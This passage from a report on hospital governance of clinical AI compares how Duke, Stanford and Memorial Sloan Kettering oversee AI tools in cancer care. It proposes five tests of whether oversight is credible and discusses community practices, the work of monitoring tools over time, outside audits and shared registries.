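Suppose software that summarises records omits a patient's earlier heart failure, and a pharmacist notices before the patient receives a drug that could damage her heart. The pharmacist reports a near miss and flags it as involving AI. A clinical reviewer for AI, a monitor from the central governance team and the tool's owners then join the usual safety investigation. The reviewer records the cause, severity and potential harm, and the owners carry out the remedy. Staff escalate severe events to the leaders of AI governance when necessary. Problems that are not safety events, such as a tool that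 fits badly into the clinic's routine, go into a separate central record.

Dashboards show the governance, patient-safety and quality committees how often problems occur, how severe they are, and which tools and locations they involve. Duke normalises the counts by usage so that a tool does not look dangerous merely because it is widely used. For instance, a tool with 12 reports in 60,000 uses has a lower rate (two per 10,000) than one with six reports in 5,000 uses (12 per 10,000).

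Even a normalised count of reports can rise without any increase in incidents. Suppose AI contributes to 100 incidents a year, and staff recognise its part in 40 and report half of those, so the committee receives 20 reports. If training helps staff recognise AI's part in 80 incidents, and they still report half, the committee receives 40 reports, although patients are no worse off. Punishing departments for rising numbers would discourage them from reporting.

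Joyce and colleagues recommend that every health system decide in advance how it would pause a tool and what staff would do without it. If the record-summarising software went offline, for example, oncologists would have to read the original notes, and the clinic might need to book fewer patients until it returned. Joyce and colleagues do not name who at Duke can stop a tool.

Stanford Health Care puts more emphasis on the rank of the people involved. Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that senior executives sit on the governance committees themselves instead of waiting for reports. Before a project starts, staff use a method developed by data scientists at Stanford's medical school to assess whether the AI would be fair, useful and reliable. They then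 monitor the technical system, the model's performance and its effect on operations. Sharp does not say who can approve a tool over objections or stop one already in use.

The executives' presence probably makes it easier to act on a committee's concerns, since they control money and staff. It may also make the committee less independent. Stanford's assessment includes the value a project would bring, which can mean revenue, savings or shorter hospital stays, and the executives are responsible for those results. Parker and colleagues think executives should set the strategy for AI, and that governance should be a separate job of judging whether individual tools are safe and fair.

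Stanford has a chief data scientist but no chief AI officer, because its leaders do not see making AI work as one person's job. Sharing that responsibility makes sense for finding good uses of AI, but a hospital is safer with a named person whom staff can call to stop a dangerous tool.

### Five tests of credibility

The following five tests assess whether outsiders have reason to believe that a hospital's programme would detect a fault and act on it. This report developed the tests from the evidence on oversight, and no regulator or professional body has issued them as a standard.

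1. Can a named person or committee stop a tool without the consent of those who chose it?
2. Are the people who judge a tool independent of those who gain from its use?
3. Can they see how the tool performs on the hospital's own patients, including how many of its errors clinicians catch?
4. Can staff and patients report a fault, and does someone with expertise in AI examine the report?
5. Does the hospital publish what it did in response to faults?

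The tests depend on one another. A committee that can stop a tool but has no performance data would not know when to stop it, and a committee with both the power and the data might still hesitate if its chair had developed the tool. The table compares what staff or close colleagues have said publicly about each programme.

| Test | Memorial Sloan Kettering | Duke Health | Stanford Health Care |
|---|---|---|---|
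| **Authority to stop a tool** | The committee reviews plans and suggests changes. Summerville names nobody who can stop a tool. | Tools have named owners, and severe events go to governance leaders. Joyce and colleagues name nobody who can stop a tool. | Executives sit on the committees. Sharp names nobody who can stop a tool. |
| **Independence** | Several professions take part, but the hospital also develops AI itself and with companies. | Governance staff join investigations, alongside the tool's owners. | Executives who want returns from AI also help to govern it. |
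| **Performance data** | Adverse events, drift, use and impact | Trends in faults by tool, place and severity | System integrity, model performance and effects on operations |
| **Reporting of faults** | The hospital tracks adverse events, but Summerville does not explain how people report them. | Staff use an AI flag in the incident system. | Sharp does not describe a route. |
| **Published action** | First-year counts and two case studies | A description of the process, without counts of tools stopped or changed | General statements about ending unsuccessful projects |

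Duke does best on reporting faults, and Memorial Sloan Kettering on publication. These accounts give the least detail on the most important test, authority to stop a tool. Any of the three may well give someone this authority in an internal document, but patients and visiting doctors cannot rely on a rule they have no access to. MSK Library's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that only people with hospital credentials can open Memorial Sloan Kettering's AI policy of June 2025. Mount Sinai Health System, another New York hospital group, has made its *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) public.

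It is hard for any leading cancer centre to judge AI tools independently. Memorial Sloan Kettering's researchers develop models that predict how patients will respond to treatment, and the hospital creates others with outside companies. Its experts are therefore unusually well qualified to judge such models, but they are also more likely than most to know the people who made them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Sloan Kettering to pilot AI governance platform* reports that the company ALIGNMT AI joined the hospital's innovation hub and is testing a platform there for monitoring AI risks, so even the governance software involves a partner. A hospital in this position should disclose any financial interest in its partners, and committee members should not vote on tools they helped to create.

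Joyce and colleagues recommend that one team deploy a tool and another oversee it, with no shared members if possible. The pharmacist's report would then go to someone who had not promised that the software would work.

Patients have the weakest route for reporting faults. A woman may notice that a letter lists the wrong breast, but she cannot report an AI error if she does not know that AI drafted the letter. Joyce and colleagues note that patients are often the first to detect other kinds of harm, but most AI tools in hospitals are largely invisible to them. At Duke, patient relations staff also file reports, so a patient's complaint can reach the reporting system if the staff recognise that AI was involved. A public list of the hospital's AI tools would help both staff and patients, and Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could produce one from their internal inventories.

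A hospital's AI committee could publish how many tools it refused, restricted or stopped, and why. This would be more informative than the number of registered models, which shows only that the committee has been active. For example, it might report that it reviewed 40 tools in a year, refused three, limited five to certain patients and switched off two, one of them because it missed too many lobular cancers. A system biography could supply the details, and a short public summary would not have to identify any patient.

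### Governance in community cancer practices

Duke, Stanford and Memorial Sloan Kettering are large academic institutions. Many Americans with cancer receive treatment in community hospitals and practices, which have less money and fewer specialists. The Association of Cancer Care Centers surveyed 168 cancer-care staff in 36 states between May and August 2025, of whom 46% worked in community settings. Its questions about governance covered 90 respondents who had used, introduced, governed or evaluated AI for their organisations:

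| Practice | Respondents who said their organisation had it |
|---|---|
| Several disciplines take part in decisions about AI | 43% |
| Formal review before clinical use | 42% |
| Training or guidance for staff | 42% |
| Evaluation of bias or effects on equity | 23% |
| Openness about how tools produce their outputs | 23% |
| Clear accountability for decisions or errors involving AI | 19% |
| Outside evaluation or benchmarking | 14% |

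Formal review before use is more than twice as common as clear accountability afterwards. A hospital with only formal review could approve a tool properly but have nobody in charge if it fails.

The association did not report results for community settings separately, so its figures do not show how common these practices are there. If half of the 90 respondents worked in community settings, the 42% for formal review could mean 22% there and 62% in academic centres, or 42% in both. The practices are probably less common in community settings because they have fewer staff for the work, but the survey results are not enough to confirm this.

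The sample is also small, with 90 respondents. Even if they were chosen at random, the true figure for clear accountability could be from about 12% to 28%. They were probably not typical, because people interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Several may have worked for the same organisation. If any respondents did not know about their hospital's committee, the survey would make governance look rarer than it is, although a committee unknown to staff who work with AI would be of little use to them.

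Perhaps more importantly, 55% of all respondents used AI tools that their organisations had not officially approved, for tasks such as summarising patients' histories and looking up research before tumour boards. None of the five tests can protect patients from a tool that the committee does not know about. Stanford faced the same problem when ChatGPT appeared, and built a secure version that any employee could use. It then watched how they used it and developed the most useful applications. A small practice could not build its own version, but it could buy an approved tool and give staff a short written list of what they may use and which patient information they must never enter.

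Patients seldom take part in AI governance. According to the association, clinical leaders were involved at 71% of organisations, and patients or carers at 21%. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, which combines recommendations from several published frameworks, lists patients among the people who should sit on a governance committee. The hospitals that Parker and colleagues spoke to also wanted this, but reported legal and practical obstacles to letting non-employees see the full review. Some consulted existing patient committees instead, and others asked ethicists who know about patients' opinions. An ethicist can describe what patients tend to think, but is less likely than a patient to know that a hospital's automated messages confuse people having chemotherapy.

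### Whether committees become paperwork

In one of the association's focus groups, the leader of a supportive care programme in a community setting called governance "a double-edged sword" because rigid committees can slow useful tools. Governance also takes a lot of work. At Bryan Health, a smaller health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, five groups covering clinical matters, information technology, law, quality and data each have 12 questions about a proposed tool, so a full review involves 60. Bryan Health limits the work by first deciding which tools need a full review, but it is still working out how to monitor tools once they are in use.

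Monitoring often receives less attention than approval. Parker and colleagues found that hospitals monitored AI tools mostly during the pilot and the first period of use, although many interviewees wanted monitoring to continue. Software can get worse a year after launch, which a form completed beforehand cannot detect. But the work of monitoring grows with the number of tools. If someone spent four hours every three months on each model, monitoring 26 models would take 416 hours a year, and monitoring 100 would take 1,600, which is close to a full-time job.

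Some AI also arrives without a purchase that would alert the committee. A records system that the hospital bought ten years ago may start summarising notes after an update. In *Scaling AI for Operational Impact & ROI*, slides he presented after moving to a software company, Stetson says AI features are reaching health systems "fast and furious". Parker and colleagues agree that such upgrades are hard to spot. Procurement staff can require vendors to announce them, and the committee can spend less time on tools that would do little harm if they failed, such as bed-cleaning schedules, than on tools whose errors could kill a patient, such as those used for chemotherapy orders.

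The objection that committees produce paperwork is therefore partly right, but it applies mainly to reviews that treat every tool alike and end at launch. A hospital could run a drill to find out whether its committee has practical power, which approval forms don't show. On an ordinary weekday, the committee would declare a tool unsafe and measure how long the warning took to reach every clinic, how many staff kept using the tool, and whether staff knew what to do without it.

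### What small hospitals can share

A more serious objection is that governance takes more staff and resources than some hospitals have. Some governance teams Parker and colleagues encountered had only one to three people, and these teams relied more on developers' performance figures and informal feedback from pilots than on tests with local data. Hospitals also told Parker and colleagues that AI governance could not keep depending on volunteers. Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, stresses in DiMe's interview *Beyond Deployment* that much of the work begins after launch. The interview describes most American health systems as lacking the infrastructure and resources for this work.

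CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York, adds that small organisations have little power to negotiate contracts with vendors and must keep retraining staff as people leave. It directs them to free worksheets, registers and checklists from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, whose governance playbook of May 2026 covers eight areas from policy to training. With these materials, a small practice doesn't have to invent its own procedures, but it still needs staff to examine mammograms and answer the telephone when a tool fails.

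Independent cancer practices would benefit more from sharing staff than from sharing forms. In some large health systems, a central team reviews each AI tool in detail and individual sites decide whether to use it. Ten practices could copy this by jointly paying for a data scientist and a clinical reviewer. Each practice would still need a named person who knows its patients and can switch a tool off, since the shared team might be hundreds of miles away and not know that the practice's new scanner produces different images.

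Pooling data also solves a problem for small hospitals, which may see too few errors to recognise a pattern, however much they spend. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools and reports back to each participating organisation. Joyce and colleagues present it as an early example of how hospitals could detect falling performance sooner. Each hospital still has to decide how to act on the registry's reports.

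### Outside checks on self-review

Even a well-funded committee is still reviewing its own institution. Its members may have recommended the tool, and the hospital may have advertised it. Publishing a failure could also invite lawsuits, which gives the hospital a reason to keep quiet. For example, IBM's own specialists and customers found that Watson for Oncology had made unsafe recommendations, but the public learned of them from journalists.

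Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider legal protections for hospitals that share information about AI incidents. This could encourage honesty, but overly broad protection might prevent injured patients from learning what happened. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the investigation while requiring the hospital to tell affected patients and publish how many tools it stopped or changed.

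An outside auditor could also choose 30 incident reports at random and check whether the hospital investigated and acted on each one. If the hospital had mishandled 10% of its reports, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If it had mishandled 2%, the chance would be only 45%. The auditor would also need evidence from outside the reporting system, such as interviews with nurses or a review of patients' records, because the sample would not include faults that nobody reported.

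An audit is also more convincing if an accrediting body or regulator appoints the auditor and publishes at least a summary. A hospital that chooses its own auditor, sets the questions and keeps the result private will learn something from the audit, but outsiders will not. American hospitals already have accreditation that covers patient safety, so AI could be added to an existing inspection.

Government can also prompt hospitals to act by asking them for information. In September 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospital chief executives for a list of the commercial decision-making tools they used and the name of whoever was responsible for checking each tool for unequal effects. Parker and colleagues say this made clear that health systems needed a central inventory. A hospital that cannot produce such a list does not know which tools it should be overseeing, though having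 one does not show that the checks were done well.

National screening programmes could locate faults more easily than any single hospital because they can compare many hospitals doing the same task. English mammography readers already have to compare their annual results with those of their peers. If each service also recorded the AI's version and score, the readers' decisions and any cancer that appeared later, the comparison could help distinguish software faults from local ones. Suppose twenty services use the same software. If one misses twice as many cancers as the others among similar women, the problem probably lies in its readers, equipment or settings. If all twenty get worse after an update, the software is the more likely cause.

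This model works best where everyone performs a standard task and the answer eventually becomes known. It would suit mammograms and cervical smears, and perhaps radiotherapy outlines if experts agreed on reference cases. It would be much less useful for treatment advice, where the right answer often stays unknown. A national programme would also need to be independent. If the same officials were responsible for saving readers' time with AI and for reporting the cancers it missed, someone outside the programme would need to check their figures.
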